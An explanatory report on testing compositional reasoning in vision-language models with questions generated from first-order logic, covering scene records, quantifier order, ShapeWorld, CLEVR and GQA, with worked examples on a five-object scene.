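# Testing compositional reasoning in visual question answering with questions generated from logic

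## Visual question answering, scenes and first-order logic

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task its familiar form, in which the question can be about anything in the picture and the answer is usually a word or two. Their examples include "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?". They collected about 760,000 questions by asking crowd workers to stump an imaginary smart robot with questions that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer.

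Most systems now tested this way are vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images and text together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes several families. Some, such as CLIP, only score how well a text fits an image. Generative models write text, and a VQA question is an ordinary prompt for them.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a common generative design with three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts each vector into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted patches and the question as a single sequence and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nothing in this pipeline has to list the objects in the picture, and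 no component is designed to check a claim such as "every cube is red" against each cube in turn. Training may or may not produce something equivalent inside the network, so this has to be tested.

### Why researchers wanted to compute the answers

A test needs correct answers to compare with, and in the VQA dataset people supplied them. Agrawal and colleagues gathered ten answers to every question from ten different workers, because they expected disagreement: "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be fair descriptions of one object, and some questions draw both "yes" and "no". They scored an answer with the formula

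accuracy = min(number of workers who gave that answer / 3, 1)

so that three matching workers out of ten earn a model full marks. Suppose six workers say "yes" and four say "no". Both answers then score 1, and a model that picks either one cannot get the question wrong. That is a sensible way to treat colour names. It is a poor way to find out whether a model can handle "every" and "not", where one answer has to be right and the other wrong.

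Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge*, had already asked what "truth" could mean in a task where people disagree. They noted that some categories, such as "night stand" and "cabinet", have no clear boundary between them. People can also judge position from the viewer's perspective or the object's, and Malinowski and Fritz thought it at least difficult to define words like "beneath" and "over" with logical predicates. They proposed replacing the unique true answer with "social consensus", scoring a machine by how close its answer is to several human answers.

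In generated tests, by contrast, a program produces new scenes, questions and reference answers on demand. Their builders keep the test world so simple that people have little left to disagree about, with a handful of shapes and colours and one stipulated meaning for "left". Agrawal and colleagues had earlier made 50,000 clip-art scenes so that researchers could study reasoning without the difficulty of recognising things in photographs, but people still wrote the questions and answers.

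A second motive was diagnosis. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, a benchmark of rendered shapes, pointed out that on the earlier datasets it was hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from poor recognition, poor reasoning or a gap in common knowledge. Right answers could also be misleading. People tend to ask "What covers the ground?" when the ground has snow on it, so a system can learn to reply "snow" without understanding the scene. If a program computes the answer, the tester at least knows which facts about the scene, and which operations on them, lead to it.

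### The scene record

To compute an answer, a program needs a scene record, which is a searchable, structured list of the objects in the image, their attributes and the relations between them. In a rendered test, the program first creates this record by picking the objects and their places, and then draws the picture from it. For photographs, somebody has to look at the finished image and write the record afterwards. Researchers usually call the record a scene graph, because it can be drawn with objects as nodes and relations as the lines between them. *Visual Genome* (2016), a large dataset of annotated photographs, assembles its scene graphs from smaller graphs, each covering the objects, attributes and relationships in one region of the picture.

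A small scene will do for most purposes. Five objects stand in a row, and this is the record:

| Object | Place from left | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | large | red | cube |
| B | 2 | small | red | sphere |
| C | 3 | small | blue | cube |
| D | 4 | large | green | cylinder |
| E | 5 | large | blue | sphere |

Some questions, such as "What colour is object D?", can be answered by reading one cell of the table. Others need a rule for combining cells that gives the same answer no matter who applies it. First-order logic provides such rules.

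### First-order logic

First-order logic is a formal language with a small vocabulary and an exact definition of when each of its sentences is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) builds the language in layers, starting with constants and predicates. Constants name single objects (here A to E), and predicates stand for properties or relations. A one-place predicate such as Red takes one name, and a two-place predicate such as LeftOf takes two. Putting names into a predicate gives an atomic sentence, such as Red(A) or LeftOf(A, B), which has no connectives or quantifiers. An atomic sentence that is true in this report's five-object scene states an atomic fact.

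Whether an atomic sentence is true depends on what its words stand for, and a model settles that. A model is a pair, M = ⟨d, I⟩. The domain d is the set of objects under discussion. The interpretation I assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each one-place predicate, and a set of ordered pairs to each two-place predicate. For the five objects in the row:

- d = {A, B, C, D, E}
- I(Red) = {A, B}, I(Blue) = {C, E}, I(Green) = {D}
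- I(Cube) = {A, C}, I(Sphere) = {B, E}, I(Cylinder) = {D}
- I(Large) = {A, D, E}, I(Small) = {B, C}
- I(LeftOf) contains ten pairs, from (A, B) to (D, E)

This is the same information as in the table, grouped by property instead of by object. Red(A) is true because A is in I(Red). LeftOf(C, B) is false because the pair (C, B) is not in I(LeftOf), although (B, C) is.

Connectives build larger sentences out of smaller ones, and each has its own rule for truth:

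- ¬P ("not P") is true when P is false.
- P ∧ Q ("P and Q") is true when both parts are true.
- P ∨ Q ("P or Q") is true when at least one part is true, so it covers the case of both.
- P → Q ("if P then Q") is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case.

The last rule makes Cube(D) → Red(D) true, since D is a cylinder and the condition never applies.

The English sentence "D is red and A is red or B is red" has two readings, which first-order logic distinguishes with brackets. (Red(D) ∧ Red(A)) ∨ Red(B) is true because B is red, while Red(D) ∧ (Red(A) ∨ Red(B)) is false because D is green. The formal language requires these brackets, and logicians can prove that every formula breaks down into its parts in only one way. Exactly one rule applies at each stage, so a sentence can never have two truth values in the same model, and the answer cannot be split as it was in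 the workers' six-to-four vote.

Quantifiers express generality using variables, such as x and y, which stand for objects without naming them. The universal quantifier ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is at least one x". The logic is "first-order" because these variables range only over objects, not properties. To evaluate a quantified sentence, one tries objects from the domain as values of the variable. A sentence that begins with ∀x is true if every object makes the rest of the sentence true, and one that begins with ∃x is true if at least one object does. The Open Logic Project's *Introduction to First-Order Logic* illustrates the second rule with a domain of 0, 1 and 2 and a predicate P that holds of 1 and 2. Although P does not hold of 0, ∃x P(x) is true because P holds of 1.

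English sentences about "every cube" and "some cube" translate into different logical patterns, which beginners often mix up. "Every cube is large" becomes ∀x (Cube(x) → Large(x)), which is false in the scene because C is a small cube. With ∧ in place of the arrow, the formula would require all five objects to be cubes. "Some cube is green" becomes ∃x (Cube(x) ∧ Green(x)), which is also false. With an arrow in place of ∧, the formula would be true because B is not a cube, which makes Cube(B) → Green(B) true, and ∃x requires only one such object.

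The language usually also includes a sign for identity, which makes some counting possible. "There are at least two cubes" is ∃x ∃y (Cube(x) ∧ Cube(y) ∧ ¬(x = y)), and A and C make it true. Without ¬(x = y), A could serve as both x and y.

### Two sentences about the same scene

Consider "Every cube has the same colour as some sphere". Written as a formula, with SameColour as a two-place predicate that holds between objects of equal colour, it is

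∀x (Cube(x) → ∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ SameColour(x, y)))

The outer quantifier covers all five objects, so each one has to be checked. B, D and E pass because they are not cubes. A is a red cube, so it passes only if some object is a red sphere, and B is one. C is a blue cube, and it passes because E is a blue sphere. All five objects pass, so the sentence is true.

Now take "Some sphere has the same colour as every cube":

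∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ ∀x (Cube(x) → SameColour(x, y)))

This time a single sphere must match both A and C in color. A, C and D are not spheres. B matches A but not C, since B is red and C is blue. E matches C but not A. No object meets the condition, so the sentence is false.

A grid of cubes against spheres makes the difference visible:

| | B (red sphere) | E (blue sphere) |
|---|---|---|
| **A (red cube)** | same | different |
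| **C (blue cube)** | different | same |

The first sentence requires a "same" somewhere in each row, and the sphere may change from row to row. The second requires one column with "same" all the way down. Moving both quantifiers to the front shows how little separates the two:

∀x ∃y (Cube(x) → (Sphere(y) ∧ SameColour(x, y)))

∃y ∀x (Cube(x) → (Sphere(y) ∧ SameColour(x, y)))

In any scene that contains a cube, these are equivalent to the two formulas above, and they differ from each other only in the order of the quantifiers. Both use the same words for shapes and colours and are evaluated on the same picture, so a model that only detected cubes, spheres and some matching colours would have no basis for answering "true" to one and "false" to the other.

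In any scene that has a cube, the second sentence implies the first, because if a single sphere matches every cube, then every cube matches some sphere. The converse does not hold, since the first sentence is true of the five objects and the second is false. If C were red, both sentences would be true, with B as the sphere that matches both cubes, and the scene would no longer distinguish them.

### The image in the place of the model

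So far, the model has been a table, and the picture has illustrated it. In *Natural Language Semantics With Pictures*, Schlangen (2019) proposes treating the image itself as the model. He observes that textbooks of formal semantics are vague about what a model is, beyond some representation of the situation a sentence describes. A photograph also represents a situation. On his proposal, a sentence is true of an image exactly when the image shows the sort of situation the sentence describes.

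Schlangen illustrates this with a photograph of tennis players in which annotators marked thirteen objects, which form the domain. The annotators also described two of these objects as "the woman in white" and "the woman in black". This gives part of the interpretation, since the set for "woman" must include at least these two. To conclude that it includes *only* these two, we must assume that the annotators applied the word wherever it fits. Schlangen calls this an exhaustivity assumption and warns that it is in general unwarranted, because the people who built these collections did not aim for complete descriptions.

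How much an omission from the scene record matters depends on the logical form of the question. If a record correctly lists a red cube, "There is a red cube" is true however much else is missing. But omissions can change the truth value of sentences with "every" or "not". If an annotator describing the five-object scene overlooked E, the record would contain no blue sphere to match C, and "Every cube has the same colour as some sphere" would be false. If the annotator overlooked C instead, A would be the only cube on record, B would match it, and "Some sphere has the same colour as every cube" would be true. Either omission reverses a reference answer even though every remaining entry is correct. Rendering the picture from the record avoids this error, provided that every object in the record is visible in the picture.

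Logic teachers used pictured models well before anyone tested neural networks on them. *Tarski's World*, by Barker-Plummer, Barwise and colleagues, gives students a program for building three-dimensional worlds out of blocks and describing them in first-order logic. It is named after Alfred Tarski, whose definition of truth is used above. Students judge whether a sentence is true in the world on the screen, and if they are wrong, the program leads them through a game that exposes the mistake. In the five-object scene, a student who insisted that some sphere has the same colour as every cube would have to choose a sphere. The program could respond to B with cube C, or to E with cube A, and in either case the two blocks would have different colours.

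Like *Tarski's World*, a generated VQA test uses blocks and automatic marking. But while the student in *Tarski's World* can read the formula in symbols, a VLM typically gets an image and an English sentence, so it has to work out what is in the scene and how the sentence is structured before it can judge whether the sentence is true. The VLM also answers yes or no, and a guess will often be right, so it is unclear how much a correct answer shows about the model's ability.

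Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Here that ability is compositional reasoning, which means working out the answer to a complex question from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The concept of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality cannot be observed directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that when construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

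## How a formula becomes a question with a known answer

A generator makes the picture and the question from the same data, so it can compute the answer before any model is tested. It samples a scene record and draws the image from it. It then samples a formula, computes its truth value on the record, discards unsuitable items, balances the answers and translates the formula into English. Generators differ in the order of these steps and in how much they choose at random, and both affect what we can conclude from a correct answer.

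In *SHAPEWORLD*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) built a generator of this kind for flat pictures of coloured shapes. Each picture comes with a one-sentence caption, and the model being tested must decide whether the caption is true of the picture, which amounts to a yes/no question. Kuhnle's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds* (2020), describes a later and fuller version of the program.

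### Sampling a scene and drawing it

ShapeWorld starts from a "world model", its term for a scene record. It lists the objects with their positions, shapes, colours and other attributes, and the program draws each value at random from a range set by the experimenter. The 2017 experiments used eight shapes and seven colours on a 64×64-pixel canvas. Rotation and pixel noise also varied, although no caption mentions them.

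Objects placed at random can land on top of each other or run off the edge. The program therefore uses rejection sampling. It draws a value, checks it against a list of constraints and draws again if the check fails. Kuhnle either forbids overlap or lets other shapes cover at most a quarter of any shape. Overlapping objects of the same colour must also differ clearly in shade. Without such rules, the record could list an object that nobody can make out, and the reference answer would be wrong about the visible picture.

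Spatial relations need similar care, because people may disagree about which of two objects is further left when their horizontal positions are close. In CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues kept small horizontal and vertical margins between the centres of objects. *Hob-VL* (Wang, Anand and Narang, 2026), a benchmark of "and", "or" and "not" questions, includes a task about spatial relations in photographs. It treats a left–right comparison as unknown if the two reference points are no more than 6% of the image width apart.

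Kuhnle's solution was a logic with three truth values: true, false and ambiguous. One object counts as "to the left of" another only if the horizontal distance between them exceeds both a set minimum and the vertical distance. The claim counts as false only if the first object is clearly to the right. All other cases are ambiguous, and the program discards any picture and caption that produce one. The answer to a question about "left" therefore never depends on an object that is high above another and only slightly to its left.

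*Going Beneath the Surface* (2019), a study of image captioning, uses ShapeWorld because the program returns the world model along with each image and caption. The study can use this record to check whether a captioning model's output is true, even if ShapeWorld never generated that sentence.

### From world model to caption

A generator can start with a scene and produce a sentence about it, or start with a sentence and build a scene to fit. Kuhnle explains that each choice has a drawback. Random scenes seldom fit complicated statements, so a program that starts from scenes tends to produce an uneven mix of sentences. Starting from the sentence avoids this, but scenes built to fit a sentence may contain telltale patterns that are hard to find. ShapeWorld and CLEVR both start from the scene.

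Starting from the scene can also create unwanted correlations between the wording and the picture. A random picture is more likely to contain one red square than four, while four shapes of any kind are common. If a program just described each picture, small numbers would go with specific descriptions and large numbers with vague ones. Kuhnle's program therefore chooses the quantifier, relation and connective, and whether the caption should be true or false, before it looks at the scene. It takes only the shapes and colours from the scene.

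Inside the program, a caption is a semantic graph. Nouns in the graph correspond to objects, adjectives to attributes and phrases such as "to the left of" to relations. Each piece has a fixed effect on sets of objects. "Red" filters a set down to its red members, for instance, and a quantifier compares the sizes of two sets. The program gets the meaning of the whole caption by combining these effects. Kuhnle and Copestake illustrate this with "Most squares are green and there are some circles which are blue", which the program evaluates as

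(number of green squares / number of squares > 1/2) ∧ ∃x (Circle(x) ∧ Blue(x))

The right-hand part is ordinary first-order logic, but the left-hand part goes beyond it, since no first-order formula expresses "most" for scenes of every size. ShapeWorld also lacks part of first-order logic, because Kuhnle left out free nesting of quantifiers. A relation such as "above a circle" always means above at least one circle, never above every circle, so no caption tests the effect of swapping the quantifiers' order.

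The English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar of English, then turns the graph into a sentence. It handles details such as singular and plural verbs, and it turned "blue" into "which are blue" in the example above. CLEVR uses templates instead. It has 90 families of questions, with about four wordings each, and its program fills slots such as the colour and material in "How many red metal things are there?". Kuhnle objects that template systems struggle even with "a" and "an". But Johnson and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite their templates, which added some of the variety of human phrasing.

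ShapeWorld makes false captions either by sampling a second, unrelated world model or by altering a true caption. An altered caption can be true by accident. In the five-object scene, changing "There is a red cube" to "There is a blue cube" would produce another true sentence, because C is a blue cube. The program therefore checks every supposedly false caption against its scene and keeps it only if it is false. The later version usually changes a single detail of a true caption, which makes the result much harder to reject than a caption that is wrong in every respect.

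### What the models of 2017 did with ShapeWorld

Kuhnle and Copestake specified constraints for the generator instead of releasing a fixed set of test items, and the constraints for testing differed from those for training. In three of their four tasks, the training data never contained a yellow rectangle, a cyan ellipse or a magenta cross, although it contained other yellow things and rectangles of other colors. In two tasks, the test scenes had more objects than any training scene.

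OneShape shows a single object with a caption such as "There is a blue rectangle", and MultiShape uses the same kind of caption for scenes with several objects. Spatial has captions such as "A red circle is to the left of a cyan semicircle". Quantification has captions with "no", "the", "a", "two", "most" and "all".

Kuhnle and Copestake trained several neural networks from scratch on each task. One saw only the caption. Another multiplied a vector for the image by a vector for the caption. Two used co-attention, a method for linking regions of the image with words and phrases, which they applied either to both inputs in parallel or to each in turn. These were the test accuracies, in per cent:

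| Task | Caption only | Multiplied vectors | Co-attention (parallel) | Co-attention (alternating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneShape | 50 | 66 | 78 | 77 |
| MultiShape | 67 | 72 | 69 | 68 |
| Spatial | 50 | 54 | 64 | 55 |
| Quantification | 56 | 58 | 78 | 78 |

On OneShape, the co-attention networks had scored 90% and 92% under the training constraints, and their scores fell by more than ten points on the new combinations. The MultiShape scores are less informative than they look, because a network given no image scored 67% and the best network given the image scored only five points higher.

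Spatial relations were the obstacle. The objects themselves were easy to recognise, and a network trained only to classify shapes and colours reached about 98%. Kuhnle and Copestake could trace the weak scores to their cause because they could make the generator produce only one kind of item. They found that the network with multiplied vectors had mostly learned to answer "false". It correctly rejected 98% of the captions made by swapping the direction in a true caption, but it accepted only 4% of the true captions that used general words such as "shape".

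On the Quantification data, the parallel co-attention network scored 78% overall, but it never scored above 62% on test sets restricted to a single quantifier, and it got 51% on "all". These results are puzzling because scores of 62% or less cannot average 78%. Some quantifiers may have appeared with true captions more often than others in the mixed set, which would have made the word itself a clue. Kuhnle and Copestake conclude that the networks had not fully learned the quantifiers and may have relied on rough estimates of number or majority. The single-quantifier scores support at least the first part of that conclusion.

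### Sampling formulas recursively

ShapeWorld's captions follow a limited set of patterns. A program can generate formulas of arbitrary shape by growing them as trees, with connectives, negations and quantifiers at the internal nodes and atomic formulas at the leaves. In 2025, two groups published programs that generate complex formulas for testing language models on text alone.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, grew their trees from the root by repeated random choices. Their procedure needs only small changes to work with objects in a scene:

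```
SAMPLE(depth, vars):
    if vars is empty:
        return QUANTIFY(depth, vars)
    if depth = d_max, or with probability 1 − p_deeper:
        return a random predicate applied to variables from vars
    choose a node type with probabilities p_conn, p_neg, p_quant
    if connective:
        choose ∧, ∨, → or ↔ with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1
        return SAMPLE(depth + 1, vars) joined to
               SAMPLE(depth + 1, vars) by the connective
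    if negation:
        return ¬ SAMPLE(depth + 1, vars)
    if quantifier:
        return QUANTIFY(depth, vars)

QUANTIFY(depth, vars):
    choose ∀ or ∃ with equal probability
    choose a kind K of object, such as Cube or Sphere
    x ← a new variable
    body ← SAMPLE(depth + 1, vars with x added)
    if x does not occur in body: return body
    if ∀: return ∀x (K(x) → body)
    if ∃: return ∃x (K(x) ∧ body)
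```

The call SAMPLE(0, ∅) starts the process. The list `vars` records which variables a leaf may use, so no variable can appear outside the scope of its quantifier. The program removes any quantifier whose variable does not appear in its body, because that quantifier has no effect. Malek and colleagues use the same rule. The sign ↔ ("if and only if") joins two formulas into one that is true when both have the same truth value.

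They set the probability of going deeper to 0.8. In a task about evaluating formulas, they used a connective 85% of the time and a negation 15% of the time, with no quantifiers. In a second task, picking out the negation of a formula from four options, they used connectives 60% of the time, negations 20% and quantifiers 20%.

The maximum depth strongly affects how large the trees get, and without a limit some would never stop growing. A connective has two branches and a negation has one, so with the first group of settings each node has on average 0.8 × (0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 1) = 1.48 branches. The average number of nodes per level grows by that factor at each step down, to about 5 at depth 4 and about 50 at depth 10.

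*On the logical skills of large language models* (Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2025) instead uses sentences asserting that sets with certain relations exist, for example that some X, Y and Z exist such that X is a member of Y, Y is a member of Z and Z is a member of X. The program first draws a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow for each relation. It then writes out the sentence, and can insert negations that make it harder to read without changing its truth value. In the main test sets, the number of variables ranged from 3 to 15 and the number of relations from 2 to 10.

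There are infinitely many sets, so such a sentence can't be decided by trying every value of X. Ibragimov and colleagues proved that a sentence of this form is true exactly when its graph has no cycle containing a "member of" or "proper subset of" arrow. The graph of the example above has such a cycle, so the sentence is false. The researchers made half the sentences true and half false. They kept claims that a set is a member of itself out of half of the false sentences, because a model could easily detect those claims.

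### When a picture supplies the facts

In the evaluation task of Malek and colleagues, the program starts with a formula. It assigns random truth values to the atomic statements until it has one assignment that makes the formula true and three that make it false, and the language model has to find the one that makes it true. If the facts come from a picture, they are already fixed when the program samples the formula, so the program has to change the formula or draw another scene to get a different answer.

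The program also needs a way to evaluate quantifiers. Malek and colleagues never had to decide whether a quantified formula was true, because they used quantifiers only in the negation task, where the correct option follows from rules for rewriting formulas. Their predicates could be meaningless strings of twenty letters, but a predicate in a visual test has to describe something people can see in the image, and the program must be able to determine from the record whether it is true of each object.

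Facts in a picture also constrain one another, so some combinations of truth values cannot occur. No object in ShapeWorld is both red and blue all over, so "No red cube is blue" is true in every picture. This sentence is not a logical truth, so a program that screens only for logical truths would not remove it. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in their generated scenes by building each question from ten statements, each about the colour or shape of a different object. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of truth values are therefore possible. The drawback is that their yes/no questions have no quantifiers and test only combinations of separate facts.

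### One item from tree to answer

Suppose the sampler, with a maximum depth of 4, produces this tree:

```
∀x (Cube)
└── ∃y (Sphere)
    └── ∧
        ├── LeftOf(x, y)
        └── ¬
            └── SameSize(x, y)
```

Written on one line, the formula is

∀x (Cube(x) → ∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ LeftOf(x, y) ∧ ¬SameSize(x, y)))

A program can turn this into English by giving each node a fixed phrase: "For every cube there is a sphere such that the cube is to the left of the sphere and it is not the case that they are the same size." A shorter version is "Is every cube to the left of some sphere of a different size?". The long version is less ambiguous (the short one could also mean a single sphere for all the cubes), but literal renderings quickly become very long. Wang and colleagues used a fixed grammar that repeats every statement in full wherever it occurs, and their median yes/no prompt was about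 1,900 words, compared with 371 for the same question in symbols.

The program computes the answer from the record of the scene, which contains five objects, from left to right: a large red cube (A), a small red sphere (B), a small blue cube (C), a large green cylinder (D) and a large blue sphere (E). For cube A, the program tries sphere B, which is to the right of A and smaller, so A passes. For cube C, it tries B again, but B is to the left of C, so it tries E, which is to the right of C and larger. Both cubes pass, so the reference answer is "yes".

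That took three pairs of objects. Trying every object for x with every object for y would have taken 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. In general, k nested quantifiers over n objects give up to nᵏ combinations, because each choice for the outer variable starts a full pass through the inner ones. Ten objects and three nested quantifiers give up to 1,000. Quantifiers that stand side by side, as in "Every cube is red and some sphere is blue", need only n checks each. Computing the reference answer therefore takes almost no time. These counts are upper limits, and a model may need far fewer checks.

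### Discarding and balancing

The program can now reject questions that are badly formed or too easy. Johnson and colleagues call a question ill-posed if it has no definite answer. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. If the scene contains only one cube, they call the question degenerate, because the mention of the sphere is unnecessary. Most random ways of filling a complex template produce ill-posed or degenerate questions, so generating questions at random and discarding the bad ones would take too long. CLEVR's program instead fills one slot at a time and abandons a whole group of possibilities as soon as the scene rules it out. For instance, if there is no sphere, it never tries any question about what is to the right of one.

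Formulas that are nearly always true or nearly always false are another problem. Wang and colleagues keep a formula only if it is true for 10% to 90% of the possible combinations of facts. Changing any one fact must also change the answer for at least 2% of the combinations. Kuhnle's program rejects captions such as "A square is a square", which no picture could make false.

Even after this, one answer may be more common than the other. CLEVR's program rejects surplus questions until the answers within each family are roughly even. Wang and colleagues assign each item a "yes" or "no" in advance and put a "not" in front of the entire formula if its answer doesn't match. Even when the totals of "yes" and "no" are equal, the split within one type of formula can be uneven.

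A second program can check the first. Wang and colleagues parsed their English prompts back into formulas with separate software and recomputed the answers. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses small synthetic scenes on a 4 × 4 grid and questions such as "Is every triangle either yellow or teal?" It reports no mismatches when its 9,000 answers were recomputed. Such checks catch errors in the logic but not errors in the record, which are a greater risk with photographs than with rendered scenes.

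### Idle items

An item can pass all these checks and still not test what its formula seems to test. If changing some feature of the formula would leave the answer the same in that scene, a model could misread the feature and still answer correctly. Such an item is idle with respect to that feature.

The worked item shows that this depends on which change one has in mind:

| Change to the formula | Resulting question | Answer |
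|---|---|---|
| None | Is every cube to the left of some sphere of a different size? | Yes |
| Drop the size condition | Is every cube to the left of some sphere? | Yes |
| Remove the negation | Is every cube to the left of some sphere of the same size? | No |
| Swap the quantifiers | Is there one sphere that has every cube to its left and differs in size from all of them? | No |

The item would catch a model that confused "different" with "same" or took the quantifiers in the wrong order, but not one that ignored size. No "yes" item of this form could catch a model that ignored size, because dropping a condition only makes the sentence easier to satisfy. Catching that error requires a "no" item, such as the question in the third row, whose answer changes to "yes" if the model drops either the size condition or the "left of" condition.

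Now leave size out and look only at the order of the quantifiers:

∀x (Cube(x) → ∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ LeftOf(x, y)))

∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ ∀x (Cube(x) → LeftOf(x, y)))

These sentences have the same truth value in every scene that contains a sphere, so they are a poor test of quantifier order. As with the earlier pair about colour, the second implies the first. For the other direction, suppose that every cube is to the left of some sphere, and take the rightmost sphere. No sphere is further right, so every cube is also to the left of this one, and the second sentence is true. In the five-object scene, the rightmost sphere is E.

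The argument works whenever "left" means a lower position along a single direction, as it does in CLEVR. It has a small gap under ShapeWorld's stricter definition, because the rightmost sphere might be too far above or below a cube to count. In that case, the second formula would be ambiguous instead of false, and the program would discard the item. "Behind" in CLEVR and "larger than" also rank objects along one scale, so quantifier order makes no difference with them either.

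"Has the same colour as" is different, because no sphere can match both a red cube and a blue cube. The first sentence is true and the second false whenever the cubes have at least two colours and each of those colours also occurs on a sphere. The five-object scene meets this condition.

The order of the quantifiers makes no difference in most random scenes. If two cubes and two spheres are each given one of CLEVR's eight colours at random, the cubes differ in colour with probability 7/8, and the spheres then match both of them with probability 2 × (1/8)² = 1/32. The order therefore matters in 7/256, or about 3%, of such scenes. With only three colours, it matters in 4/27, or about 15%. Kuhnle's program has a setting that makes shapes and colours more likely to recur once they have appeared. He recommends it for statements about quantities, and it should help here too.

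Johnson and colleagues found much the same thing in CLEVR questions that were neither ill-posed nor degenerate. For each question, they looked for the "effective question", the shortest one that gives the same answer in the same scene. In one scene with two brown cubes and a cylinder, "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" shrinks to "What color is the cube?". The full wording is needed to single out one cube, but a model that picked the wrong cube would still answer "brown". On questions about attributes, the accuracy of the systems they tested was not clearly related to the length of the original question, but it fell as the effective question got longer. Counting the operations in a formula can therefore make a test look harder than it is.

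A generator can detect idle items by evaluating the altered formula on the same record and comparing the two answers. For the colour example with eight colours, it would have to draw about 37 scenes to find one where the answers differ, which takes a computer very little time. But the test can't keep only those scenes. Since "some sphere matches every cube" implies "every cube matches some sphere", the answers differ only when the second sentence is true and the first is false. Every question of the form "every cube … some sphere" would then have the answer "yes" and every question of the form "some sphere … every cube" would have the answer "no", so a model could get full marks without using the picture. The test therefore also needs scenes in which both sentences are true and scenes in which both are false, even though quantifier order is idle in all of them.

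## Which parts of logic the main benchmarks test

A benchmark score is evidence only about the kinds of formula behind the questions, so it matters which fragment of logic, meaning which symbols and patterns, those formulas use. CLEVR does not test quantifier order, because its questions cannot place "some" within the scope of "every". Questions in some later benchmarks can, and a few benchmarks use counting words that first-order logic cannot fully express.

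### Chains of functions over shapes and photographs

CLEVR has 100,000 pictures of three to ten shapes and about a million questions. Each question corresponds to a program built from a small catalogue of functions, most of which work on the output of an earlier one. Take "Are there any spheres to the right of the green thing?" and the five-object scene, where D is the only green object and the blue sphere E is the only one to its right. The program runs like this:

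| Function | Output |
|---|---|
| scene | {A, B, C, D, E} |
| filter by colour: green | {D} |
| unique | D |
| relate: right | {E} |
| filter by shape: sphere | {E} |
| exist | yes |

In first-order logic, the question is

∃x ∃y (Green(x) ∧ Sphere(y) ∧ RightOf(y, x))

Strictly, "the green thing" also implies that nothing else is green, which would add ∀z (Green(z) → z = x) to the formula. But CLEVR's generator discards the question unless exactly one object fits, so this condition is true in every item and a model never has to check it.

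The rest of the catalogue covers "and" and "or" (as the intersection and union of two sets), having the same size, colour, material or shape, counting, and comparing two counts. It has no "not" and no "for all". The functions can still express "Every cube is red" indirectly, by checking whether the number of cubes equals the number of red cubes. In the five-object scene those numbers are 2 and 1, so the answer is "no".

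That trick fails when one quantifier depends on another. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, a system that turns questions into Python programs, give the example "Is there a brown object behind every red sphere?". One translation is

∀x ((Red(x) ∧ Sphere(x)) → ∃y (Brown(y) ∧ Behind(y, x)))

CLEVR's "relate" function accepts only a single object. If there are several red spheres, the "unique" function raises an error, and no function in the catalogue goes through them one at a time.

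CLEVR's functions can express "Every cube is to the left of some sphere" if "relate" can take a whole set of objects and return everything that stands in the relation to at least one of them. The sentence is then true if the number of cubes equals the number of cubes to the left of some sphere. Johnson and colleagues used this version of "relate" when they computed their "effective questions", but CLEVR's own questions never use it.

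The systems of 2016 had trouble even within this fragment. When asked whether two objects share an attribute, they all scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. The best system, which could focus on selected parts of the image, reached 52% on counting. On questions about an attribute, it scored 92% when the question chained two spatial relations but 74% when "and" joined two branches.

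*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied the same idea to photographs. Hudson and Manning took Visual Genome's scene graphs for about 113,000 images, cleaned up the vocabulary, and used a program to fill in 524 sentence patterns from the graphs. A slot for an object can hold a longer description, so "the apple" may become "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator". This gave 22 million questions, which they cut to 1.7 million to even out the answers. Because annotators leave things out, Hudson and Manning also ran object detectors to check that an object was absent, or the only one of its kind, before relying on that fact.

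"Is there an apple on the black table?" is a typical GQA question:

∃x ∃y (Apple(x) ∧ Table(y) ∧ Black(y) ∧ On(x, y))

This has the same form as the CLEVR formula, with a much larger vocabulary: 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. GQA adds some negation ("Is there a necktie in the picture that is not red?") but drops counting. It also has one universal type, as in "Are all the people there the same gender?":

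∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ Person(y)) → SameGender(x, y))

Both quantifiers are universal here, so swapping them changes nothing.

The best model scored 54.1%, and people scored 89.3%, based on a majority vote of five people on each of 4,000 questions. On questions with "and" or "or", the model scored 70.0% and people scored 88.5%, although a network given only the question scored 61.7%.

Hudson and Manning also measured consistency. If the answer to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" is "yes", then the plate must be to the right of the apple, and there must be a red fruit to the left of the plate. For every question q that a model answers correctly, let E(q) be the set of questions whose answers follow from it. Then

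consistency = the average, over all such q, of the share of E(q) that the model answers correctly

People scored 98.4% for consistency and the best model 81.6%. The model's score looks less impressive beside the 62.4% scored by a network that saw only the image and had an accuracy of 17.8%. That network has to give the same answer to every question about a picture. Presumably, when "yes" was right for one question, it was often right for the questions that followed from it. The measure also ignores contradictions that begin with a wrong answer.

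### Whole questions as building blocks

*VQA-LOL* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) instead builds logical questions from the human-written questions of the VQA dataset, combining them with "and", "or" and "not". It uses only yes/no questions on which all the annotators agreed, about a fifth of the dataset, so that each question has a definite truth value.

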